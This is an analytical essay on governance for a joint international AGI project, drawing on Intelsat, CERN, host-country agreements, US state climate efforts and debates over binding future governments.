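Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its plan, kept working while its members renegotiated its founding agreements. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the founders needed only two years to set the organisation up because they made this promise and were few in number.

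The founders based votes on expected use of the satellites, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. About a dozen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system. The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink before the permanent terms were due. American negotiators knew they would have to give up some control and tried to prolong the interim period as long as possible.

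The talks began in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise behind the final text. The conference could settle disputed passages by a two-thirds majority. When the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, they capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition lasting until 1979. The members also made it easier to set up separate regional satellite systems, which the United States had opposed.

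The 1964 agreements helped by limiting what the members could reopen. The permanent terms had to protect members' existing investments and keep to the aim of a single global system. The interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones were ready, so nobody could shut down the satellites by stalling. This suited the United States, which kept its majority while the talks lasted.

### Interim rules for an AGI project

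Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) proposes temporary rules for the first project to build AGI, with a binding promise to renegotiate them. It argues that the project might quickly develop far more capable AI and become powerful enough to dominate every government. In that case, whoever wrote its rules would be designing something like a world government. Forethought doubts that anyone could do this well in advance, and expects people to do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Its draft treaty sets the deadline for renegotiation at five years after the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

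Tying a deadline to an event offers some protection against political reversal, because no government can plan years ahead to be in office when the deadline arrives. But the members might disagree about when they had built AGI, so the draft lets an expert committee decide if necessary.

The plan's main weakness is that the strongest member may have no reason to give up control when the terms are renegotiated. The United States gave up control of Intelsat after years when everyone had expected its lead to shrink. With AGI its lead might grow, and Forethought accepts that it might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Countries that expect to become stronger usually want to reopen the terms, as the African coffee growers did. In an AGI project that country could be the United States, and it might use the renegotiation to remove the protections its allies won at the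 start.

The draft's voting rules would not solve this. Changing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any change it disliked, and any four founders could block a change that it wanted. The draft has no rule for what happens if they are still deadlocked at the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its majority indefinitely. If they lapsed, the United States, with half the data centres on its territory, would be better placed than anyone else to carry on alone.

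The founders could change the default, for example by having the treaty cut the American share of the votes to 40% five years after AGI unless the members agree otherwise. The United States would then have to persuade the other members to let it keep its majority, whereas under the current draft the other members would have to persuade the United States to give it up. A government with a decisive lead in AI could ignore the rule, but it would have to break the treaty openly.

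The members could also renegotiate earlier, while the United States still needed its allies' chipmaking industries. Forethought points out that this dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. The negotiators would get better advice if they waited until after AGI, but by then the allies might have nothing the United States needed.

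## Can a project with its own legal standing survive a member's exit?

A member that gives notice or lets its term lapse withdraws its funding and gives up its vote. Whether it can also take some of the equipment depends on who owns it. Under Intelsat's interim agreements, the members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they had paid. An organisation with legal personality owns its equipment itself, so a departing member has nothing of its own to remove.

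### How an organisation becomes a legal person

In September 1948 members of a Zionist extremist group murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation, but traditionally only states could bring claims under international law, and the UN Charter did not settle whether the organisation could bring one.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice found that the UN was an "international person" that could enforce its rights by bringing claims, though it was neither a state nor a "super-State". The Charter gave the UN permanent organs and specific tasks, required members to assist it, and gave it legal capacity and immunities on their territory. The UN had also signed agreements with states. The Court reasoned that the UN could not carry out its functions properly without rights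 and duties of its own.

They also argued, on practical grounds, that if the UN could not bring a claim, 58 or more foreign ministries would have to act together each time. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and by 11 votes to 4 that it could also claim for the harm to the victim. Israel, which had not yet joined the UN when they ruled, paid about $55,000 the following year.

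A joint AI project could use the same reasoning against one of its own members. If the United States failed to deliver chips it had promised, the project could demand compensation without persuading Japan and Germany to confront the United States. But a right to bring a claim doesn't guarantee a court to hear it. The judges noted that a tribunal needs the consent of the state concerned, and only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice. So the project would still need the binding arbitration that ITER lacks.

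The opinion is also less help against non-members. The judges thought non-members had to accept the UN's legal personality because its fifty founders represented the vast majority of the world's states. Nine founders of an AI project could not make that argument, so a non-member such as China might refuse to recognise the organisation. That would matter little unless the project owned property or did business in China.

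### Who owns the machines and owes the debts?

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), for example, gives CERN legal personality in its member states, so the laboratory can own equipment and sign contracts there in its own name. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, so a government that withdraws cannot order CERN's engineers home.

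Since the first seven years of CERN's convention ended, a member has been able to leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. The convention does not provide for a refund. If CERN dissolves, any surplus goes only to the countries that are still members, in proportion to everything they have paid since joining. A country that paid for 40 years and left a year before the dissolution would get none of it. CERN must dissolve if it has fewer than five members, but it had 23 in 2023.

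A project with its own legal personality still owns its chips after a member leaves, but it loses that member's payments. If the member paid 4% of the budget, the others would each have to pay about 4% more to fill the gap, whereas if it paid 52%, they would have to more than double their payments. If they didn't, the organisation might be unable to pay for the electricity to run its chips.

Separate legal personality also makes lenders and suppliers nervous. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that traded tin to steady its price, ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that only the council was liable for the debts. The governments later settled for £182.5 million, a fraction of what the creditors had claimed.

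Chipmakers would probably want advance payment or government guarantees before filling a large order for a new AI organisation. Guarantees could help keep the project going, because a government that guaranteed an order would still owe the supplier after leaving the project.

### Spain leaves CERN and comes back

Spain joined CERN in 1961 (CERN, *Spain joins*) and soon struggled to pay its share, which was about 4.2% of the budget, or some 3 million Swiss francs a year. CERN cut this by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966. When Spain asked for another 35% reduction from 1967, the finance committee refused (CERN, *Spain quits*). The council did allow a 20% reduction, according to the Spanish physicist Aguilar-Benitez (2023) in *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)*.

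In the summer of 1968 Spain asked for a 50% cut in its CERN contribution for five years and announced that it would otherwise leave. The official reason, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982), was that Spain could not afford its share of a budget that was growing to pay for a new accelerator. Spain had also offered to host that accelerator at El Escorial, near Madrid, but its site was not shortlisted. Aguilar-Benitez suspects that this disappointment was mostly an excuse.

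Spain then asked CERN to suspend its notice while it looked for a way to stay. Spain gave up in June 1969, and its exit took effect retroactively from 31 December 1968. Under the convention's current wording, notice given in the summer of 1968 would have taken effect at the end of 1969. The other members don't seem to have insisted on another year of membership from a country that was struggling to pay.

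Spain's exit barely hurt CERN. In 1973 CERN's scientists discovered neutral currents, a way in which the weak nuclear force acts, and ten years later they found the particles that carry that force. Spain did worse, because three leading researchers left its national nuclear laboratory and some of the laboratory's doctoral students stayed abroad. The few researchers who remained studied photographs of particle tracks from CERN, whose physicists kept helping them. In 1973 a CERN committee approved an experiment that the Spanish researchers had proposed.

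These contacts made it easier for Spain to return. It applied in February 1982, and in June the council agreed to readmit it, with reduced contributions for six years, rising from 30% to 83% of the normal amount. The Socialists won the Spanish election in October, and the new government went ahead with the plan. Membership resumed in January 1983. CERN's *Spain rejoins* describes the return as a renaissance for Spanish particle physics.

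Spain fell behind on its payments to CERN in 1992 and 1993, and again in 2011 and 2012, when it owed 137 million francs. Aguilar-Benitez concludes that his country is "not the most reliable partner". Still, by 2023 it had remained a member for 40 years and was paying about 7% of members' contributions.

Spain's withdrawal was an easy test for CERN. Spain paid little and hosted nothing, and Francisco Franco's dictatorship, not a newly elected government, made the decision to leave. CERN also has to publish its results, so Spain could keep reading them. A joint AI project would probably stop sharing its models with a country that left, which would give that country a stronger reason to return but make it harder for its scientists to keep up.

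### When one country owns the project

Some joint projects have no organisation of their own, because one member's government runs them. An office in the US Defense Department manages the F-35 programme, Belfield's closest analogy for an AI project. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey says it had paid about $1.4 billion, but it never received the aircraft built for it, and the US Air Force bought them.

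A project led by one country is simple for that country and quick to set up. A junior partner can leave without stopping the work, but the project depends completely on the lead country's government. When NASA suspended the Lunar Gateway, its partners owned modules but had no organisation that could continue building the station.

The case of European XFEL suggests that a company under national law can work around a partner without deciding what should happen to that partner's shares. European XFEL, which runs a huge X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company with shareholders from a dozen countries. Germany's DESY laboratory is the largest shareholder, and Russia's Kurchatov Institute holds roughly a quarter of the shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company suspended cooperation with Russian institutions and kept the laser running, while Russia remained a shareholder.

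Banks and suppliers are familiar with companies, and a company's creditors know which courts to use. But a company normally has no immunity from the country where it is registered. The Suez Canal Company was legally Egyptian, though its shareholders were mostly French and British. Egypt nationalised it in 1956 and kept the canal, paying the shareholders compensation under an agreement reached two years later.

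EFAI, which a consortium would own, may end up closer to XFEL than to CERN. That would be reasonable for a project of its size. Forethought's much larger project would need better protection, particularly from its main host.

### What a host promises

An international organisation usually signs an agreement with its host country. The host promises that the organisation's premises will be inviolable, meaning that police and other officials may not enter without permission. It also protects the organisation from most lawsuits, searches and seizures, exempts it from many taxes and customs duties, and lets its staff and their families enter the country.

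The 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States also covers electricity, water and gas. If the supply is at risk, American authorities must give the UN's needs the same importance as those of essential government agencies. An AI project would need a stronger version of this clause, because a data centre can use as much power as a city, and a hostile government could cut it off and blame a shortage.

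CERN has needed agreements with two host states. Its lawyer Favre (2017) explains in *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* that it settled in Switzerland under a 1955 agreement and later expanded into France. CERN can negotiate with both states as a party in its own right. Its *Draft Agreement* on radiation safety, for example, lists France, Switzerland and CERN as the parties.

A host agreement can restrain a hostile legislature. In 1987 Congress ordered the closure of the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. A federal judge ruled the next year that the law did not clearly override the host agreement with the UN, and the mission stayed. But five months later the American government refused the organisation's leader, Yasser Arafat, a visa to address the General Assembly. The UN protested and moved the debate to Geneva.

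### How can a host agreement end?

The leading case arose from a proposal to move the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office from Alexandria, Egypt, to another country. Some members wanted the move after Egypt made peace with Israel, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951*. In May 1979 a regional sub-committee recommended it. The WHO's agreement with Egypt had a clause providing for negotiations and two years' notice, but members disagreed about whether the clause applied to a move.

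The International Court of Justice avoided that dispute in *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980). It held, by twelve votes to one, that Egypt and the WHO had a general duty to cooperate in good faith whatever the clause meant. Both had to consult about whether and how to move the office, then negotiate the arrangements for an orderly transfer. Whichever side wanted the move also had to give reasonable notice.

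The judges did not fix the length of notice, because it depended on the practical work involved. For guidance, they pointed to the Vienna Convention, which requires at least 12 months when a treaty only implies a right to leave, and to other host agreements, whose notice periods included six months and a year. They also advised negotiators to draft these clauses more carefully. The opinion was not binding, but the office remained in Egypt.

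For an AI project, reasonable notice should mean enough time to build a replacement data centre and connect it to a power supply. The founders could write this into the agreement by setting a minimum number of years and requiring the host to keep the electricity on until the move is complete. The WHO opinion would support these terms, but it still allows the host to end the arrangement eventually.

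NATO's experience with France shows that even a large organisation can move quickly. In March 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's military command and told the alliance to remove its headquarters and foreign troops from the country by April 1967. NATO opened its new military headquarters in Belgium on 31 March 1967. The alliance survived because its other members still wanted it, and because it had to move officers and files, which are easier to relocate than a power station.

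The United States gives weaker protection to organisations that rely on its general law. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the president can grant an organisation immunities by executive order, and can limit or withdraw them by another order. The act does not require years of notice. The protection also narrowed in 2019, when the Supreme Court held that organisations relying on the act can be sued over commercial activities, as foreign governments can. A project that sold access to its AI could therefore face lawsuits over those sales.

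The act generally applies only to organisations in which the United States takes part. If the United States left a joint AI project that kept half its data centres there, the project could lose its legal basis for immunity in the country. A separate host agreement, approved by Congress and written to continue after an American exit, would avoid this problem. A later Congress could still override the agreement within American law, but would have to do so clearly.

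### If the host of an AI project changes its mind

ITER's founders forbade their host to leave, but a host can take control of a project without leaving it. An American government that turned against a joint AI project could send police to the data centres, cut off their electricity or cancel foreign researchers' visas. It could also use export controls to stop the project from shipping its chips abroad. The other members might win a legal claim years later, but by then the chips would be out of date.

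Some parts of the project would be easier to save than others. Staff could copy the model weights to another country in advance, although each copy would give spies another target. The project could move its chips if the host allowed it, but not its buildings or power connections. Researchers who are citizens of the host country may not want to leave.

Forethought's kill switches and divided weights might leave the host with chips but no usable model, though a host with most of the expertise could train a new one. Legal personality would still help the other members hire the remaining staff, collect insurance and sign contracts for a new site, but only if the organisation had money and records outside the host's reach.

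### Several hosts or a small one?

Splitting the data centres among countries protects against losing everything at once. Suppose each host country has a 10% chance of turning hostile during an electoral term, independently of the others. With one host, the project has a 10% chance of losing all its computing power. With four equal sites in four countries, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least one site rises to 34%.

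Whether splitting the project's computing power across four sites is an improvement depends on how much the project can do with three. If it needs all four to train a model, the split makes an interruption more than three times as likely. To survive the loss of any one site, the project must build spare capacity. If it needs 100 units of computing power, each of the four sites must have about 33, for a total of 133. With two sites, the total would be 200.

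Forethought's plan would put half the data centres in the United States. An American reversal would still stop the project if the other half could not train a competitive model on its own. If the other half could, the members would have paid for twice the computing power they needed. Separate sites also need separate guards and power supplies, and the distance between them slows training.

Another way to split a project is to make each part useless alone. CERN's largest accelerator runs in a ring beneath the border between France and Switzerland, so neither country could run experiments by seizing the section on its own territory. This wouldn't work as well for chips, because half of a computing cluster is still valuable.

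A small host would have less ability to exploit the project alone and more to lose by angering the other members. Local support might also be easier to win in advance. In 1953 opponents of CERN forced a referendum in the canton of Geneva, and about 69% of voters backed hosting it. Any later politician who wanted to expel the laboratory would have had to justify going against that vote.

The main practical drawback is electricity. A data centre using 1 gigawatt continuously would consume about 15% as much electricity as all of Switzerland, and a 5-gigawatt one more than three-quarters as much. A small country might also struggle to protect the site from spies or armed attack, and the US government could still restrict the site's supply of American-designed chips.

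## Can states, cities, companies and universities stand in for a government that leaves?

When a new government takes a country out of a joint project, states, cities, companies and universities that supported the project may want to carry on. They might continue the agreed policies at home, keep up contacts abroad until a friendlier government takes office, or try to replace the money and votes the national government has withdrawn. American climate policy since 2017 is the longest test of how well this works.

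### The governors' answer to Trump

On 1 June 2017, the day Donald Trump announced the first American exit from the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington state launched the U.S. Climate Alliance. It has since grown to two dozen governors, whose states and territories hold nearly 55% of the American population and 60% of the economy, according to the Alliance's *2025 Annual Report*. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump ordered the second exit, the co-chairs wrote to the UN climate secretariat. In the letter, which the Alliance published, they promised to keep working towards the Paris goals and to report on their progress.

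The members' share of national emissions is smaller than their share of the population. The U.S. Climate Alliance's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) puts their share of emissions at 43%, which means they emitted nearly 40% less per person than the rest of the country. Part of the difference arises because their residents buy goods made elsewhere, so counting emissions from everything those residents consume raises the members' share to 52.4%, according to IREES's *Can U.S. multi-state climate mitigation agreements work?*.

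A broader coalition, America Is All In, also includes cities, businesses, universities, tribes and faith groups. Its co-chair Gina McCarthy has claimed that it represents two-thirds of the US population and more than half of US emissions (TAG24's *100 local US leaders to attend COP30 climate talks*). But members don't necessarily control the emissions they represent. A mayor, for example, may run the city's buses but not the power station that supplies the city.

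### How much did the states cut?

The Alliance's members cut their combined net emissions by 24% between 2005 and 2023, but the Alliance did not exist for the first 12 of those 18 years, and in its own report it credits federal policy with part of the cut. The country as a whole has cut emissions by close to 20%.

Bergquist and Warshaw (2023) provide better evidence in *How climate policy commitments influence energy systems*. They combined 25 kinds of state policy, such as renewable electricity requirements and limits on car emissions, into an index of how strict each state's climate policies were in each year from 2000 to 2020. They checked whether emissions fell in states that became stricter, after allowing for fixed differences between states and for shocks that hit a whole region. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 5% less carbon dioxide per person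 from electricity and 2% less from the whole economy. The average state's score rose by 1.76 standard deviations over the period, which implies a cut of about 3.5% across the economy.

That effect is real but small, and Bergquist and Warshaw concluded that state efforts were unlikely to meet the American target under Paris. They studied policies, many of which are older than the Alliance, so their results don't show what joining it added.

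Some of the emissions cuts the states achieve are also offset by increases elsewhere. Resources for the Future's *State Climate Policy Opportunities* modelled new clean-electricity standards in Alliance states and found that they would cut emissions in those states by 26 million tonnes in 2030 but raise them by 6 million tonnes elsewhere. Investors would move subsidised clean-energy projects into the Alliance states and build fewer in the others.

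The change of government in Washington has made the states' own pledges harder to keep. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, estimates in *2025 U.S. State Emissions Gaps* (2025) that Alliance states will miss their 2030 pledges by 542 million tonnes. This is 13% more than it estimated in 2023, largely because Congress repealed federal clean-energy subsidies. Even if the states met every pledge, they would close only about a third of the national gap. States with legally binding limits on pollution mostly lost less ground than the others, so turning a pledge into law seems to matter.

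California has such a limit but is only about halfway to its 2030 target, which it may not reach until 2034 (Los Angeles Times' *Twenty years after California's landmark climate law* (2026)). Transport is its largest source of emissions, and the Trump administration has ended federal rebates for electric cars and revoked strict exhaust rules.

Rhodium Group estimates that U.S. emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025. According to KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026), no other major economy had a dramatic increase that year. America Is All In and researchers at the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability project that existing state policies, market trends and cheaper technology could still cut emissions by as much as 46% from 2005 levels by 2035. Rhodium, which has less reason to want a high number, projects 26–35%. The Maryland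 researchers think the country could reach 56%, but only if states expand their policies and the federal government re-engages after 2028.

The states have therefore kept part of the policy going, mainly by using their existing powers over electricity and buildings, but they have not made up for the loss of federal policy.

### A delegation with no seat at the talks

The US federal government sent nobody to COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. America Is All In brought roughly 120 delegates, more than many countries, according to Business Standard's *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*. Gavin Newsom, California's governor and a likely presidential candidate, was among them.

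Eighteen Democratic members of the House of Representatives arrived at the global climate talks as observers on 14 November, less than two weeks after their party won both houses of Congress. One of them, Jared Huffman, hopes to return with an official congressional delegation, but even that would remain outside the negotiations between governments (Truthdig's *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (2026)).

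The midterm victory also did not give them the power to rejoin Paris, which only a president can do. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, expected a full return to take until 2029, according to *America is not only back, we are all in* (News, 2026). She said her party now had 56 Senate seats. If rejoining the climate convention turns out to need a new Senate vote, that would be 11 short of the required two-thirds.

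So the lawmakers had come mainly to reassure people. Sean Casten, a congressman from Illinois, called this a "really important diplomatic function" before he left (Hindustan Times' *19-member Democrat-led Congress delegation to head to COP31* (2026)). But Ansari acknowledged that it might not work. After Trump's first term, she told the summit, Democrats had assured other countries that he was an aberration, and then he won again. A visit can show that one of the two main parties still wants to cooperate, but not which party will win in 2028, which is what the partners need to know.

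It is also hard to say whether visits like this speed up a government's return. Democrats and governors attended the summits during Trump's first term too, but Joe Biden could have rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 even if none of them had gone.

Some less visible work may be more useful to a future president. The Environmental Protection Agency published an inventory of American greenhouse gases every 15 April, as the climate convention requires, until it stopped in 2025. The University of Maryland published one on the same date in 2026, according to *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in* (Chemnick, 2026). The researchers made *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* comparable with the official series, so a later government could resume that series without a gap in the data. They also state that it is not an official inventory or a submission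 to the UN, so it doesn't fulfil the government's obligation under the convention.

California has maintained its own foreign ties by signing memoranda with other governments. Its recent partners include Brazil, Denmark and Kenya (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom inks new global partnerships at COP30*), and it added Portugal during COP31 (Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026)). Most of the memoranda promise joint research or shared expertise, and a few have had practical results. For example, British Columbia sent experts to help fight the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 under a 2023 memorandum on wildfires.

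### Who can pay, and who can vote?

Private donors have replaced US government funding at least once. When Trump stopped paying the UN climate secretariat in his first term, the billionaire Michael Bloomberg sent it $4.5 million, and in January 2025 he promised that his foundation and other donors would cover the US share again. Private donors can cover that share because the secretariat is small, but no foundation could cover the US share of Forethought's project.

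American states found a different kind of substitute after the federal government left the World Health Organization. In January 2026 California joined the WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, and Illinois and others followed. The network links several hundred health agencies, laboratories, universities and charities, which share information about outbreaks and send experts to help. It had always admitted institutions as well as governments, so the states could join without a rule change. They regained a source of early warnings, but they did not get a vote in the World Health Assembly, where only countries can vote, and joining did nothing about the unpaid American dues.

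British and Swiss researchers had much more money behind them while their countries were outside the EU's Horizon Europe programme, which began in 2021. Both governments wanted to take part, but the EU kept Britain out during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland and excluded Switzerland after the Swiss abandoned talks on a broader treaty.

Researchers in Britain and Switzerland could still join many projects if they brought their own funding, but they generally could not lead them. They also could not hold European Research Council grants, among the most prestigious in European science, at universities in either country. In 2022 the council told winners in Britain to move to an eligible country or give up the grant. Most stayed in Britain, but some moved.

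The British government promised to fund successful applicants itself and had awarded more than £1 billion by 2023. Switzerland also spent over a billion francs on replacement grants. These grants kept laboratories open, but they could not let a scientist in Zurich lead a European consortium or give her the prestige of winning a Europe-wide competition.

Universities in Britain and Switzerland campaigned unsuccessfully to separate science from the political disputes. Britain returned in January 2024, after settling the Northern Ireland dispute. Swiss researchers could apply for most of the programme again from January 2025, once their government had concluded a new set of agreements with the EU. Replacement money supported researchers in the meantime, but it came from national treasuries, and a government that had left an AI project on purpose would probably not pay its researchers to stay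 in it.

### What an American state may sign

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. Its Compact Clause also requires them to get the consent of Congress for "any Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. Taken literally, this would cover a wildfire memorandum with British Columbia. But since 1893 the Supreme Court has read the clause as applying only to agreements that increase the states' power and reduce the federal government's, and states sign many other agreements without asking Congress.

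States also cannot run a foreign policy that conflicts with the federal government's. Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Myanmar, and in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down because it interfered with sanctions that Congress had passed and let the president adjust.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further. California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, so that survivors could claim on them. President Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a voluntary fund. The court ruled 5–4 that the state's law interfered with his diplomacy, although the Senate had not approved the agreement. A president can therefore sometimes override a state's law without Congress.

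In the court case closest to a joint project, California successfully defended the link between its carbon market and Quebec's. Since 2014, companies in either place have been able to use pollution permits issued by the other. The Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the link was an unconstitutional treaty or compact and intruded on foreign policy. A federal judge in Sacramento rejected these arguments in two rulings in 2020. The Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021, so no higher court has decided the question.

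California had a stronger case in court because its carbon market agreement let either side change its own rules or leave. Leaving was easy. Ontario joined the market in January 2018, elected a new government in June and pulled out within weeks. A state that bought shares in a joint AI project and promised to pay for years would be making a much firmer commitment, so it would have a weaker case. Congress could remove the doubt by including consent to state participation in the law that first authorizes the project.

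### Could AI companies carry on alone?

AI companies own the leading models and much of the computing capacity, so they could keep a joint project running to a far greater extent than a city can carry out the Paris Agreement. A contractor could finish a training run or keep renting chips to the remaining members. A change of government in one member state would not cancel the pledges of EFAI's private partners.

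But a government can stop a company more easily than it can stop a state. California has its own constitutional powers over power stations and buildings, whereas an American company needs permission to export controlled technology. Export rules can cover chips made abroad with American tools, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it that May, before companies had to comply. A president who wanted to cut off former partners could bring it back.

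Companies may also give in before anyone orders them to. The six largest American banks had joined an alliance whose members promised to align their lending with the climate goals. All six left between Trump's election in 2024 and his inauguration, and the alliance closed in October 2025. An AI developer that hoped for defence contracts would have at least as much reason to be careful.

University researchers could do less, but they would be harder to stop. American export rules largely exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, so university researchers could keep working with former partners on open safety research. This work would not produce a frontier model, but if a later government wanted to rejoin, researchers on both sides would still know one another and some of each other's methods.

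## Is it legitimate to tie the hands of future governments?

The governors and companies that kept American climate policy going did not stop the president from leaving the Paris Agreement, but minimum terms and exit charges would restrain the government itself. Suppose a party wins an election after promising to leave a joint AI project and spend the money on hospitals. It then finds that it cannot leave for six years, or that leaving will cost $14 billion. Its voters could fairly ask what gave the previous government the right to decide this for them.

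### Does the earth belong to the living?

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* argues that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world during its lifetime but may not leave the next one to pay its debts. Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire by then.

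Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law "is not an equivalent" to having it expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a later majority from repealing a law it dislikes. His objection therefore covers commitments that are hard to undo, as well as those that later majorities cannot undo at all.

Jefferson wanted to protect the next generation rather than the next government. He thought people could bind themselves for as long as most of them were still alive, and most voters in any election were also eligible to vote in the previous one. His rule would allow ITER's ten-year ban on leaving but not its host's 35-year commitment. Adults live longer now, so the same calculation today might give a limit of more than 30 years.

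Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He thought it fair to pass on obligations that did not exceed the benefits that came with them. He also thought that people tacitly accept the laws they leave in place. The tacit consent argument is weaker when leaving a project is expensive, because a government that stays to avoid a $14 billion charge has not shown that it approves of the project.

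Madison's comparison of costs and benefits is more useful. Suppose a government pays $12 billion into an AI project and leaves its successor with $20 billion of promised payments. If the completed project will be worth $25 billion to the country, the successor gains more than it pays and has little reason to object. But if the chips are out of date and a private company sells a better model, the successor has to pay for a bad purchase. A fort or a canal can stay useful for decades, but an AI chip loses its value within years, so Madison's argument supports shorter commitments for AI than for most public works.

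Madison did not reject Jefferson's principle altogether. He hoped Congress would keep it in view as a "salutary curb" on unfair burdens.

### Bicycles and gravel

English constitutional writers argued that no Parliament can bind the next, because each has the same absolute authority as the one before. William Blackstone made this argument in the eighteenth century. American law has a similar rule for Congress.

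Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, want to abolish the rule that a legislature may not bind its successors. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and says that only a two-thirds majority may repeal it. A later majority of 55% could not lift the ban. But the earlier legislature could also have kept bicycles out by replacing the smooth paths with gravel, which the later majority would have to pay to repave. Since few people would call the gravel undemocratic, Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to forbid the two-thirds requirement.

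They also think that binding promises can be useful. A government that cannot easily default can borrow more cheaply. A country that wants to show its resolve could protect its military budget from cuts instead of stationing troops abroad, and later majorities might prefer the protected budget.

Their article drew a reply from Roberts and Chemerinsky, *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). Like other critics, Roberts and Chemerinsky insist that formal entrenchment is a different and more serious problem than laws that merely have lasting effects.

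The bicycle example suggests why they might be right. A 55% majority can repave the path if it cares enough about cycling to pay for it, but caring more or spending more doesn't give it two-thirds of the votes. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the majority can bargain for the missing votes, as Barack Obama did for New START. But the minority may refuse every offer, whereas repaving the path doesn't require its agreement.

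For a joint AI project, a ban on leaving is like the two-thirds rule, while a notice period or an exit charge is like the gravel. Posner and Vermeule compare laws that bind future legislatures with government contracts, which a later legislature can break if it pays damages. Anyone who thinks a government should honour its predecessor's contract with a builder will find it hard to object in principle to an exit charge.

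Blackstone's argument doesn't apply to an exit charge either, because the new legislature keeps its full authority to leave. Jefferson's argument still applies, because he also objected to practical obstacles. A large enough charge is effectively a ban on leaving. In the earlier example, a charge of nearly $27 billion would take almost all of the $28 billion that a member saved by leaving.

### Politicians entrench policies all the time

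Governments can bind their successors in many ways without a rule against repeal. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give the example of Social Security, the American public pension system. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to ensure that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Congress can abolish the system by an ordinary vote, but millions of people depend on it and would defend it.

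Other examples are less attractive. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature restricted public-sector unions, which usually support Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. The tax cuts Congress passed under George W. Bush were due to expire in 2010, but political observers thought Republicans had designed them to be hard to let lapse.

Levinson and Sachs recognise a policy as entrenched if it is harder to change than it would be if the majority got its way, or harder to undo than it was to create. They do not count a policy that survives only because voters still like it. By the second measure, an American treaty is the opposite of entrenched, because joining requires the votes of 67 senators while the president alone can withdraw. A project that a president joined on their own authority, with a ten-year ban on leaving, would be heavily entrenched.

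Banning only the formal methods of binding future governments can make policy worse. Levinson and Sachs note that many economists prefer a carbon tax to tradable pollution permits, but that permits attract investors who will lobby to keep them. A government that could openly protect a carbon tax from repeal might not need to choose the less efficient policy.

The founders of a joint AI project could win political support by scattering data centres across many electoral districts, but separate sites slow down training. An exit charge might protect the project with less loss of efficiency, and voters could read its terms before their government signed. This is a good reason to prefer an open restriction to one hidden in the choice of sites.

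Critics of formal entrenchment can reply that courts easily recognise a law that forbids its own repeal, but would struggle to decide which jobs programmes exist mainly to bind the next government. Levinson and Sachs accept that this might justify policing only formal entrenchment, though they doubt that anyone has shown it to be the more harmful kind.

### Binding yourself or binding your rivals

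Defenders of binding promises often compare a country to Ulysses, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster explored this kind of self-control in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he became much more doubtful about applying it to constitutions. Unlike Ulysses, politicians who write binding rules are often trying to restrain other people.

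Tying the hands of future governments looks most suspect when the current government expects to lose power. Levinson and Sachs discuss one account of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the procedures federal agencies must follow. On this account, Democrats expected to lose the presidency in 1948 and supported the law because it would make it slower for Republicans to undo their policies.

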